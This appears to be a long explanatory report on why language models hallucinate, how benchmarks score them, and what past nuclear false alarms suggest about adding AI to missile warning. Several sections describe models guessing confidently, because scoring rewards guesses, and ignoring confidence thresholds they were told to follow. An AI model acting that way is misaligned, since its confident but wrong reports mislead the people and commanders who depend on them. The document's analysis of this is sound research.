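Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a language model's errors have much in common with a classifier's, although a language model has no fixed list of labels. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Their argument covers first how a model initially learns from text, then how developers score it.

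The first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, is called pretraining. The result is a base model, which gives some probability to every plausible statement. Kalai and colleagues assume, generously, that the training text contains no falsehoods at all. They then use the base model as a judge of truth. They imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the same source as the training text and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. If there are *E* plausible falsehoods in all, the judge accepts a statement when the base model gives it a probability above 1/*E*. They prove that:

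share of false statements in the model's own output ≥ 2 × (the judge's error rate) − *V*/*E* − δ

Here *V* is the number of valid statements, so *V*/*E* is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between how often the model's output falls above the 1/*E* threshold and how often real text does.

The proof treats the judge's two possible mistakes separately. If the judge accepts a falsehood, the model must give that falsehood a probability above 1/*E*. Each falsehood makes up only 1/(2*E*) of the test, so it appears in the model's output at least twice as often as in the test. If the judge rejects a true statement, the model must give that statement a probability of 1/*E* or less. A well-calibrated model still has to produce such low-probability statements about as often as they occur in real text. The true ones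 can make up at most *V*/*E* of the model's output, so the rest of its low-probability output must be false.

For example, a question about a person's birthday has 364 possible wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know". If the judge is wrong about 10 per cent of birthday statements and the model is well calibrated, at least about 19 per cent of the model's own birthday statements will be false.

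How often the judge errs depends on the type of fact. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn from many examples, but birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can learn only the ones in its training text. Kalai and colleagues use Alan Turing's idea that the share of facts appearing exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of how much the sample is missing. If 20 per cent of birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. Their exact bound subtracts a term that shrinks as the training set grows, so the guaranteed minimum in this example is only about 8 per cent with a million training examples and 18 per cent with 100 million. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gave a simpler version of this result that did not allow for the answer "I don't know".

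DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, was asked the birthday question three times and told to give a date only if it knew it. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

Other causes add to this minimum. Training text contains falsehoods, and some questions differ too much from anything in the training data, which is another case of distribution shift. A model may also represent its input badly. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 gave two or three as the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK" because it processes text in chunks of several letters. A later reasoning model spelled the word out first and got the right answer.

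The result of a particular radar scan is an extreme case of a fact without a pattern. No amount of old text can help a model predict whether a radar in Alaska detected something four minutes ago. The model can copy the radar's report if it is in the input. The danger comes when a data feed drops out or a field is blank. Park observes in *AI Safety Under Uncertainty* that a generative model with incomplete or contradictory input may fill in content that fits what the reader expects. During a suspected attack, the reader expects confirmation from a second sensor.

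### Why later training does not remove the problem

Before releasing a base model, developers put it through post-training, which teaches it to follow instructions and, among other things, to make fewer things up. Kalai and colleagues are clear that their theorem does not imply that hallucinations must remain after this stage. A program that answered a fixed set of questions from a database, did sums on a calculator and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. It would also imitate ordinary text very poorly, so δ would be large and the bound would not apply.

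"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that hallucinations persist because most tests of language models are scored like a school exam with no penalty for wrong answers. A correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten influential benchmarks reviewed in the paper gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth gave partial credit, possibly less than for a passable answer with factual errors.

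A revised version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. It compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 20.6 per cent right and 76.8 per cent wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0 per cent right and 20.8 per cent wrong, and declined the rest. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers.

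The two halves of the argument deserve different amounts of trust. The pretraining half is a proof, and Kalai and colleagues report that later experiments by others largely support the link between one-off facts and hallucination. The proof covers only base models and sets a minimum for one cause of error, so it cannot predict how often a finished product will be wrong. It also leaves some errors unexplained, such as invented references, which have been one of the most prominent kinds of hallucination. Few books and articles should be one-off facts, because they are mentioned many times. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is worse at storing titles than a database.

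The scoring half is harder to test. Simple arithmetic shows that guessing raises expected scores under such scoring, and the paper calls the proof trivial. The claim that this is why released products hallucinate depends on how companies choose between models, and Vempala, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the same work, describes it as "entirely theoretical". GPT-5-mini is some evidence on both sides, since its lower score shows the pressure to guess, but OpenAI released it anyway.

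Post-training seems to damage calibration. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's 2023 charts for GPT-4, in which the model's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before post-training but not after. So the confidence of the version people use may be a worse guide to its accuracy than the base model's.

### What the tests of 2026 measured

The most widely quoted figures come from the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), which gives hallucination rates between 22 and 94 per cent across 26 leading models. These rates are not the percentage of everything the models write that is false.

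The figures come from a test by the company Artificial Analysis, which Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe. It has 6,000 difficult questions in fields such as law, health and engineering. The models get no documents and no web search, and the instructions state that no answer is better than a wrong one. The hallucination rate is:

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly correct answers + questions declined)

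The rate excludes correct answers. It is the share of the remaining questions that a model answers wrongly instead of declining to answer. A model that answered 95 out of 100 questions correctly and the other five wrongly would have a rate of 100 per cent.

Among the 26 models, Grok 4.20 had the lowest rate, at 22 per cent, followed by Claude 4.5 Haiku at 26 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a rate of 50 per cent, Claude Opus 4.6 had 61 and GPT-5.4 had 89. A small open model from OpenAI had the highest rate.

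A commander who receives a definite answer also needs to know how often such answers are wrong, and models can rank quite differently on that measure than on hallucination rate. When the test came out in November 2025, GPT-5 got 39 per cent of questions right and had a hallucination rate of 81 per cent, which works out to wrong answers on 49 per cent of all questions. Claude 4.5 Haiku got 16 per cent right and had a hallucination rate of 26 per cent, or wrong answers on 22 per cent of all questions. Leaving out partly correct answers, about 56 per cent of GPT-5's definite answers were wrong, compared with about 58 per cent of Claude 4.5 Haiku's. The smaller model declined to answer far more often, but the answers it did give were no more reliable.

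The same calculation works for SimpleQA. Kalai and colleagues ran four models on it in February 2026, and the shares below are calculated from their published scores.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 28% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 47% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 45% |

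The error rates on these hard trivia questions are not a good guide to performance on routine work. The column for declined questions matters more here, because it shows that three of the four models answered more than nine in ten questions, even though about half of the answers from two of them were wrong.

How often a model declines to answer seems to be partly a design choice, separate from how much it knows. *KGHaluBench* (2026) compared two older small models that each matched the facts on 38.8 per cent of questions. One hallucinated on 30 per cent of questions and the other on 59 per cent, mostly because the first abstained more readily. The drawback of caution is that a model leaves more questions unanswered, and GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of the questions in that test. Jackson and colleagues found that models with high scores on other tests could also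 have high hallucination rates. Developers have released stronger models since the Index went to press, but better performance at mathematics or programming is not a good reason to assume that they hallucinate less.

### Do instructions to be careful work?

Kalai and colleagues propose that each test question state the penalty for a wrong answer. If a correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, then answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above *t*. The penalty is 3 points for a threshold of 75 per cent and 9 points for a threshold of 90 per cent.

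A commander could give a decision-support system similar orders, for example to report a launch only when it is more than 90 per cent sure. In the February 2026 experiment, the four models declined more questions as the threshold rose, but not nearly enough. At thresholds of 75 and 90 per cent, all four ended with negative scores, so a program that declined every question would have scored higher.

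Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested such instructions on 12 versions of four small open models. At a threshold of 75 per cent, the models declined 20 per cent of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", they declined 91 per cent. With that line included, raising the threshold from 50 to 90 per cent lowered the rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have raised it. In these tests, the wording of the instruction affected how often the models declined far more than the threshold did.

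To test whether the models were following the rule but misjudging their own chances of being correct, Moon included in each prompt a candidate answer, the probability that it was correct, and the threshold. A model that followed the rule exactly would score 1 on Moon's measure, and one that ignored the threshold would score 0. The models averaged 0.04. Their stated confidence also had little connection to whether they answered. They answered only about six percentage points more often when their stated confidence was above the threshold than when it was below.

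These were small models, and the larger ones in the *Nature* experiment at least moved in the right direction. But Moon cites an earlier experiment in which GPT-4o, a large model from 2024, still declined 47 per cent of questions when the threshold was only 10 per cent. These results suggest that ordering a system to report only above 90 per cent confidence could make it report less often without making 90 per cent the actual threshold, and the people reading its reports could not easily tell.

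Moon's results also bear on the scoring argument. A training stage that tunes models towards the answers people prefer came with a nine-point rise in overconfidence on multiple-choice questions. This fits the view that post-training makes calibration worse. But Moon also cites work in which developers trained a model with the threshold in the prompt, and its decisions still did not follow the threshold. Changing the scoring alone may therefore not be enough.

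Calibration also transfers badly between types of question. Moon used labelled examples from one set of trivia questions to correct the models' self-assessments, then applied the correction to another set. At the 75 per cent threshold, the corrected system did worse than simply telling the models they could abstain. Both sets consisted of short factual questions, so they differed far less than simulated missile attacks would from a real one.

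Direct measurements of stated confidence are no more encouraging, though the ones Kalai and colleagues review are older. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, most models had a calibration error above 70 percentage points. A model with a 70-point error might state 85 per cent confidence on average and be right 15 per cent of the time. Kalai and colleagues warn against using calibration error as a hallucination rate, because a model that was always wrong and always stated zero confidence would have a calibration error of zero.

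### Summaries, which are closer to what a warning centre would need

Tests of memory are likely to overstate the errors a model would make in warning work, because a program that summarises sensor and intelligence reports is given the facts. The AI Index also covers a test by the company Vectara of how often models add false information when they summarise news articles. Among the top 15 models, the rates ran from 1.8 to 5.4 per cent. The year before, a different set of top models had rates from 1.3 to 2.9 per cent.

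These rates are much lower, but a warning centre would still notice them. Suppose software wrote one summary for each missile that the crew at Buckley handles, and 2 per cent of them contained a false detail. On a quiet shift with 20 missiles, a false detail would appear about every two or three shifts. On a day with 300 launches, there would be six. Sensor reports are shorter and more regular than news articles, so the true rate could be lower. Most of the false details would be harmless, such as a wrong time or place name. Nobody has published a figure for the ones that would matter, such as an invented launch or a detection credited to a second sensor that saw nothing.

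A summary can also mislead by turning an opinion into a fact. The AI Index describes KaBLE, a set of 13,000 questions that tests whether models can tell what someone believes from what is true. The 24 models tested are mostly from 2024 and early 2025. The newer ones handled a third person's false belief correctly 95 per cent of the time, but a false belief of the user's own only 63 per cent of the time. This is fairly reassuring for a model summarising a report that a site operator suspects a launch, but less so for a model talking with a commander who mentions suspecting one.

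### Invented detail in sharpened satellite images

Kalai and colleagues point out that a generative model can process images as sequences of tokens, as it does text, so their analysis is not limited to words. Analysts who follow another country's missile forces often have only coarse satellite images, so software that is supposed to sharpen them is tempting.

Engineers train image-sharpening software on pairs of pictures, one fine and one coarse, until it can produce a plausible fine picture from a coarse one. If it makes a satellite image four times sharper in each direction, it has to supply 16 pixel values for every one the satellite measured. Very many different scenes would average out to the same coarse pixel, and the satellite data cannot show which of them is real. The program picks one that is likely given its training pictures.

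In an image with 10-metre pixels, a launch vehicle 20 metres long and 3 metres wide is about two pixels long and a third of a pixel wide, so it would appear as a faint smudge. If many of the training pictures showed launchers on concrete pads, the model may sharpen a smudge on a pad into a clear launcher, with wheels and a shadow, when the real object was a fuel truck or a wet patch.

How crisp the program's picture looks depends on what the engineers rewarded. If they penalise the average difference between the program's picture and the true one, the safest output is a blend of all the likely scenes, which looks blurred. Blur is roughly the image equivalent of "I don't know". Customers tend to dislike it, so many developers also reward pictures that look realistic, and a realistic picture has to show just one scene. An exam that gives no credit for blank answers creates much the same incentive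 to guess.

An obvious check is to shrink the sharpened picture back down and compare it with the original. This catches sharpened pictures that don't match the satellite image, but the invented launcher would pass because it averages out to the same smudge. The error can then grow if the sharpened picture goes to an automatic classifier. The classifier will find a clear launcher that closely resembles its training examples and give it a high score that doesn't reflect the uncertainty in the original smudge.

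## Past false alarms and what stopped them

Missile warning systems made confident errors long before anyone proposed adding neural networks to them. Since 1960, radars, satellites and ordinary computers have several times reported nuclear attacks that were not happening. Official inquiries and declassified files show, in some cases minute by minute, what operators saw and why they did not believe it. In some false alarms, a sensor detected a real object and a computer misidentified it as a missile. In others, the sensors detected nothing and the false attack data came from NORAD's own computers.

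### Real objects mistaken for missiles

In October 1960 an American warning radar at Thule in Greenland picked up echoes from the Moon, and its computer reported an attack. This was the alarm with the supposed 99.9 per cent likelihood of an attack, and it came while the Soviet leader was in New York. An echo takes about 2.6 seconds to return from the Moon, but 0.02 seconds from a missile 3,000 kilometres away. A radar that sends pulses in quick succession can mistake a late echo of one pulse for a prompt echo of the next, which would make the Moon seem much closer. Officers quickly understood that the report was false, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

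On 3 October 1979 a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon tracked an old rocket body about to fall out of orbit and reported it as a missile launch, according to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation’s Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), an investigation by two senators. At four in the morning the Pentagon's command centre put William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, on a conference call about the warning. Odom wrote that day, in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), that one of the three West Coast radars had indicated "with high confidence" a submarine-launched missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2022) reports that he found the call "chilling" and wondered how to use the four or five minutes left.

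The radar correctly detected a falling object but misidentified it. Of the American cases, this is probably the closest to the mistake a trained classifier would make, with the same sort of misplaced confidence.

In March 1980, Soviet forces fired four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands in a training exercise. The early track of one gave a "threat fan", the area where it might land, that included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, and officers opened a threat assessment conference. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) reports that they closed it five minutes later, once tracking showed that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. A few more minutes of data resolved the alarm without a second type of sensor. Whether there is time to wait for more data depends on the distance. Marsh allowed about ten minutes between detection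 and impact for a missile fired from a submarine near the American coast, so a five-minute wait would have used up half of that time.

### An exercise on the live screens, November 1979

On 9 November 1979 NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet attack, which National Security Archive documents put at 1,400 missiles. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon's command centre and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. Engineers had been testing NORAD's new computer system with software that simulated a Soviet attack, using machines that also handled real warnings. The simulated attack appeared on the live display.

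Declassified documents show that NORAD's commander, General James Hartinger, told the Air Force he did not know whether a person, a computer or both had been at fault, and that NORAD could never reproduce the failure. Newspapers blamed a technician for loading the wrong tape, and many accounts still do.

The attack looked convincing because somebody had designed it to. According to a memo at the National Security Archive, the indications were "not immediately identifiable as spurious" to the staff on duty. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes missile crews under the Great Plains strapping themselves into their chairs and preparing to launch. NORAD officers later told Senator Hart that they had seen "a very high probability" of a false warning almost from the start. The memo is probably more reliable, since the officers had reason to reassure a worried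 senator.

Officers settled the matter by checking the raw satellite data and calling the radar sites, neither of which showed any sign of an attack, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that the test data stayed on the live system for three minutes and that NORAD needed eight to declare that no attack was under way. By then ten fighters had taken off, as had the plane from which a president would direct a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard. Eight minutes is fast for a check across a continent, but on Blair's schedule staff would already be contacting the president by then.

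The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* points out that fairly calm relations with Moscow also helped, because they made people sceptical from the beginning. Those relations worsened a few weeks later, when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan.

Before the alarm, NORAD had seen the danger of testing on live machines and asked for a separate computer, but the request failed for lack of money. Afterwards the Air Force spent $16 million on a separate test centre. Another memo at the National Security Archive describes a separate incident in which an operator's error at Buckley led staff at a satellite ground station in Australia to set a switch wrongly, which sent test data out as genuine. The test team caught the mistake, and the memo's writer wrote that the existing test procedures ruled out any false alert.

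### The chip that wrote twos, June 1980

NORAD checked its lines to the other command posts by continuously sending them messages in the same format as an attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In May and June 1980, a fault in a communications computer began randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos.

Defense Secretary Harold Brown gave Carter a detailed account of the false alarms in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). On 28 May the SAC display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and nobody acted. At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June it showed two submarine-launched missiles and soon after, 200. SAC called NORAD, which had no sign of any launch, but within two minutes SAC still ordered bomber crews to start their engines. Six minutes into the alarm, SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles. Six minutes after that, the Pentagon's showed 200, and then 220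 intercontinental missiles that had supposedly all landed.

Hart and Goldwater list three signs that the alert was false. No sensor had detected a launch, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and the command posts were seeing different things. NORAD's own screens got their data by another route and stayed correct throughout, so the officers responsible for judging an attack could not see the false data their computers were sending to everyone else.

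Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts had decided within minutes that the data were wrong, but it still took 32 minutes to end the alarm. The duty officer at the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference, partly to close the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But the conference triggered routine procedures, which led the Pacific Command's airborne command post to take off after NORAD's commander had already confirmed that nothing was coming.

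Engineers then installed a software trap to catch the fault and returned the computers to the same configuration to find its source. On 6 June the fault recurred, but the trap didn't catch it. SAC's crews started their engines again, and SAC stood them down 17 minutes later.

Investigators traced the fault to a chip that cost 46 cents. Brown later told Carter that NORAD could not make the chip fail again. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, also blamed software that did not check outgoing warning messages well enough. Afterwards NORAD stopped using blank attack warnings as test messages, added programs to verify what it sent, and installed a screen that showed its staff what the other posts were receiving. According to a NORAD paper in the National Security Archive, *3/6 June False Indications*,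 SAC also changed its rules so that it would no longer alert its crews without either medium or high confidence from NORAD or supporting data directly from the sensors.

These repairs were sensible and removed a particular fault, but they did not end false warnings. In 1985 testimony, GAO reported that "the false events have not stopped".

It is unclear which of these two alarms led to a famous series of calls to Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser. Robert Gates, later secretary of defense, wrote in his memoirs that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from phoning the president when a third call told him that other warning systems showed nothing. Gates blames exercise tapes, which points to November 1979, but Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, places the call on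 3 June 1980. The June date seems to fit better. That alarm began in the middle of the night in Washington and lasted half an hour, whereas NORAD dismissed the November one in eight minutes, and 2,200 resembles the numbers that the faulty chip produced. If the call did come in June, Brzezinski still believed in the attack some time after the duty officers had stopped believing in it.

### Petrov and the Soviet satellites, September 1983

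Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the computers at Serpukhov-15, the control centre near Moscow for the Oko satellites, reported an intercontinental missile on its way from the United States, then four more. Sunlight on high clouds, aligned with the satellites' view, had looked like engine plumes. The computer had classified the signals and sounded the alarm without human help, and Oko's designers were proud of that automation.

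The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false and later gave three reasons. He had learned to expect hundreds of missiles in an American first strike, so five made no sense to him. He did not fully trust the satellite system, which was new. Ground radars had still found nothing after several minutes.

The lack of radar confirmation was weaker evidence of a false alarm than it sounds, because ground radars cannot see over the horizon and would not have detected real missiles until well into their flight. The small number of missiles was a better reason for doubt. A report of five missiles would have been surprising even during a real attack, so the alarm was weaker evidence of an attack than its designers assumed. But this reasoning relied on a guess about American plans, and a country that wanted to kill the Soviet leadership first might have started with a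 handful of missiles. Petrov could not check any of this, and he knew for certain only when no missiles arrived.

Accounts differ on whether he reported the alarm to his superiors as false or simply held back. His commander praised him at first. He also got a reprimand for not filling in the duty log and never received a reward, which he put down to the embarrassment the fault caused the system's designers. Researchers have since modelled experiments on his decision.

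NTI's *The Man Who Saved the World* gives the usual account, that Petrov's decision may have prevented an all-out nuclear war. Blair similarly thought that Soviet leaders would have retaliated if they had been told an attack had begun and had only a couple of minutes to decide. He called the incident the closest the United States had come to accidental nuclear war. It happened less than four weeks after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, at a time when the Soviet leadership feared an American first strike.

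One reason to doubt the popular story is that Serpukhov-15 did not decide anything. The computer sent its alarm up the chain of command automatically, and any of at least three higher command centres, ending with the General Staff, could have recognised the error. A bigger objection is that Moscow may not have been ready to fire on warning alone, as the story assumes and as Washington was. Specialists on the Soviet forces argue that it planned to absorb a first strike and retaliate with whatever survived, and that in the 1980s it was moving towards firing while an attack was in progress. Under either plan, a satellite warning could at most have led to a preliminary command that readied the forces, and the missiles would have stayed in their silos until warheads exploded on Soviet territory. *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), from the PIR Center, a Russian research institute,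 has a subtitle that questions whether the story is fact or fiction.

This second objection seems strong enough to refute the claim that one officer saved the world, a claim Petrov himself does not seem to have made. But it describes only what Soviet forces planned to do, so it doesn't show that the night was safe. There is no public record of what a frightened leadership would have done with a confirmed satellite warning, or how the Americans would have read a Soviet alert. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Appendix and Supplement*, the companion to their risk model, rank the incident with an American threat assessment conference that went no further. They also cite a study of Russian procedure that describes looser rules in a crisis, when satellite confirmation could matter less and a missile attack signal could go out on radar data alone.

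### A research rocket and a text message

Barrett and colleagues place only one incident at the highest level, where a leader has to decide whether to fire. On 25 January 1995, Russian radar crews tracked a rocket rising off Norway that looked like a Trident missile from an American submarine. It was carrying instruments to study the northern lights, and Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the crews. The warning went up to President Boris Yeltsin, and Kimball notes that his nuclear command system was active. Within minutes, tracking showed that the rocket was heading away from Russia.

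The radar worked correctly that day, and the people who matched its track to a submarine missile arguably did their job too. A list of announced launches next to the screen would have helped them. A better classifier would not have helped much, because the rocket's flight really did look like a missile's.

The Hawaii alert of January 2018 was a human error in a public warning system, outside NC3. During a drill, an employee of the state's emergency agency sent a real warning of an incoming missile to people's phones, and the agency took 38 minutes to send a correction. No sensor or military computer had reported a missile.

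### How often officers had to check

These are the cases with names. For the rest, the best public figures are those that NORAD gave Marsh.

| Year | Routine missile display conferences | Display conferences on a possible threat | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
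| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

Over seven years, officers held 999 conferences on possible threats and escalated six to the next level. They never called a missile attack conference, the level that brings in the president, and Barrett and colleagues know of none since.

The three zeros at the end may partly reflect progress, but the rules had also changed. Marsh explains that by 1985 NORAD's commander would probably stop and look for a computer failure if the sensor site did not confirm a launch, whereas in earlier years a threat assessment conference might have followed. Some of the alarms of 1981 to 1983 might therefore have counted as more serious under the old rules.

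The sources also disagree on how many threat assessment conferences took place in 1980. GAO includes 6 June, which would make three. NORAD's table and the two senators list two, and *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo written that afternoon, puts the 6 June event below that level, so two is probably right. Marsh's statement that the sensor site saw nothing in any of the six alarms cannot be true of October 1979, when the radar itself produced the false report, or of March 1980, when there were real missiles in the air. These exceptions matter because a call to the sensor site exposes only errors that arise after the sensor.

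NORAD kept no records of computer faults before June 1980, but its officials told senators that a computer or communications device sent out false data perhaps two or three times a year. There are no comparable public figures for the Soviet Union, which apparently had its own accident with training data in the 1970s.

### Did the safeguards work, or were people lucky?

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had come nowhere near nuclear war in June 1980. The electronics had failed, they wrote, but "the human part correctly evaluated it". Brown assured Carter that the people reading the data would prevent any irreversible step, but warned him to expect another false alert some day. A later commentator at Warrior Maven, a defence news site, cites the senators' report to argue that talk of near misses is greatly exaggerated, because no alarm ever led to a missile attack conference.

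The best-known case against this view is *The Limits of Safety* (1993) by Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford. Sagan drew on the theory of "normal accidents", which holds that in complicated systems with little slack, small faults will eventually combine in ways that nobody foresaw. Rival theorists argue that disciplined organisations can run dangerous technology safely for a very long time through training, backup systems and learning from mistakes. According to the National Security Archive's summary, Sagan argued that the false alerts of 1979 and 1980 resulted from deeper flaws in the design of the command system, and that officials preferred to blame a cheap chip or a wrong tape. He also argued that the same errors could have ended worse if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis.

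The files support Sagan's argument that organizations learn poorly from accidents well. In November 1979, test data leaked into NORAD's live system, an accident that a separate test computer would have prevented. NORAD got that computer only afterward, and in March 1980 Hartinger was still listing it among the things to be done. In June, engineers looking for a faulty chip reproduced the fault on the live system and sent SAC's crews back to their bombers.

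His argument about coincidences is less convincing as it stands. If a few Soviet test missiles had been in the air on 9 November 1979, it would no longer have been true that no sensor had detected anything, but a few tracks would still not have looked like 1,400. A coinciding crisis would have been more worrying, because people would have been readier to believe the screen and, under NORAD's formula, one sensor would have been enough for high confidence. Blair adds that the safeguards had weakened by then, because war plans from the late 1970s included launch on warning.

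Some of the disagreement is about which events count as a test. If each of the 999 conferences on a possible threat tested the system, then a record with no launches means, with 95 per cent confidence, that the chance of failure was below about 0.3 per cent each time. If only the six threat assessment conferences were real tests, the same record is compatible with a failure rate as high as 39 per cent. People who trust the safeguards tend to have the lower figure in mind, while people who credit luck tend to have the higher one. Most of the 999 were probably easy, so the right upper limit is probably some way above 0.3 per cent.

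Some of what stopped these false alarms was there by design. Separate sensors, direct lines from the satellites to several command posts, and officers' habit of phoning the site would also have been there in worse conditions. Other factors were luck, since early November 1979 happened to be calm and the June 1980 error was crude enough to spot easily. Petrov's training was deliberate, but his distrust of a new machine was his own, and another officer on that shift might not have shared it.

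Brown worried about the opposite error, that repeated false alarms might cause someone to ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" after the June data had turned out to be false, and asked whether the controllers could have handled a real attack that began with stray data. A good record of dismissing false alarms doesn't show whether they could have.

### What carries over to AI

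None of these systems learned from data, so their failure rates can't be used to estimate how often an AI system would fail, but the ways they failed are more useful. The Mount Hebo and Oko alarms were classification errors. The November 1979 alarm is the closest example on record to a hallucination, because it showed a detailed and plausible attack that no sensor had detected. In June 1980, NORAD's assessment was sound but became false on its way to screens elsewhere, which could also happen if software rewrote the message.

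The June 1980 false alarm was the easiest of these to catch, but the signs that exposed it might not appear with a different technology. Random twos produced different numbers on different screens and showed missiles that had landed without exploding. A language model that went wrong would be more likely to report an orderly attack, with sensible numbers in a sensible sequence. If every command post read the same summary, there would be no conflicting screens either. That leaves the check that worked in November 1979, going back to the raw data.

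AI might have prevented some of these alarms. A classifier trained on enough examples of decaying rocket bodies and sunlit clouds could have labelled them correctly, and a program that compared launches with announced tests could have matched the Norwegian rocket. But someone would have had to anticipate these problems, and the people who built the original systems had not.

The record contains only false alarms that ended well, since one that led to nuclear war would probably have left no one to record it, and it covers the United States around 1980 far better than any other place or time. Blair wrote in the early 1990s that American warning failures had continued after 1980 without setting off alerts, but few of those cases have names or dates. The record is still growing. The October 1979 memo from Odom stayed secret until 2013, and the public learned of a false alert in May 1980 only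 when the National Security Archive published Brown's memo in 2012, with the details still blacked out.

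## What is publicly known about AI in warning systems

Some files on the alarms of 1979 and 1980 stayed secret for more than thirty years, so there is probably little public information about the software in warning centres today. Governments and companies do publish contract requests, press releases, speeches and testimony. These are fairly good evidence of what officials want to buy, but weaker evidence of what crews use, because militaries keep operational details secret and companies want to sell their products.

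### What American crews use now

The only AI that public sources clearly show in American missile warning is the oldest kind, rule-based programs that combine warning data. A 2025 workshop summary from the Federation of American Scientists says the United States is "likely exploring" machine learning for its nuclear forces and that its interest in generative models is unclear. The workshop was unclassified, and the summary names no systems.

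The participants judged a use less risky if real data existed to test it and people had time to check the output. They therefore put rule-based early warning among the low-stakes uses, with equipment maintenance, and planning, targeting and decision support among the dangerous ones. This seems to understate the risk of early warning, since rule-based software produced both the Mount Hebo and the Oko false alarms.

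Participants also thought that much of American NC3 was too old to run modern AI in operations. That obstacle is shrinking in missile warning. Space Operations Command, part of the US Space Force, announced that the squadron at Buckley had accepted new software for processing infrared satellite data in September 2025. It said the software, part of a programme called FORGE, would improve speed, accuracy and resistance to cyberattack. It is unclear whether any of the software is a trained model. In a sponsored interview in Breaking Defense (2024), a FORGE developer said that better technology for any part of the processing chain could be added to the system. A trained classifier could therefore enter service as a FORGE update, without a new programme that outsiders would notice.

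Two commands share responsibility for the fused warning picture. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*, Space Command runs the sensors, the Missile Warning Center and the system that fuses their data, while Strategic Command is responsible for the integrity of the warning system as a whole. Correll, who now heads Strategic Command, told the senators in 2025 that data from "non-traditional sensors", meaning sources outside the established warning network, would make warnings more accurate. These sources would also give the fusion software more data to reconcile and officers more ways to check the result.

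### Filtering out false tracks

The most direct attempt to reduce false alarms with machine learning concerns false tracks. A track is the path that software draws by joining successive detections, and a false track has no missile behind it. *Inaugural Fight Tonight winning innovation project*, from Space Systems Command, which buys the Space Force's equipment, describes a staff proposal to sort potential missile events with machine learning. It reports that Space Force personnel follow more than 6,500 of these events a month, about one every seven minutes, and that there are some 1,200 false alarms for every real event. The project had reached software development.

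The two figures can't be counts of the same thing. At 1,200 to one, 6,500 events a month would include only about five real ones, yet Hayes describes the Buckley crew handling at least six missiles on a single quiet shift. The larger ratio probably applies to an earlier stage, before existing software and operators have removed the obvious false detections.

Northrop Grumman, a defence contractor, has a similar product called False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning. It was trained on real-world data and works on data from the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), the satellites that succeeded the Defense Support Program. Reim reports in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* that the software removes four in five false tracks from the SBIRS satellites in geosynchronous orbit. John Stengel, a director at Northrop, told C4ISRNET, a defence news site, that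 more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks, and that the software must never discard a real missile.

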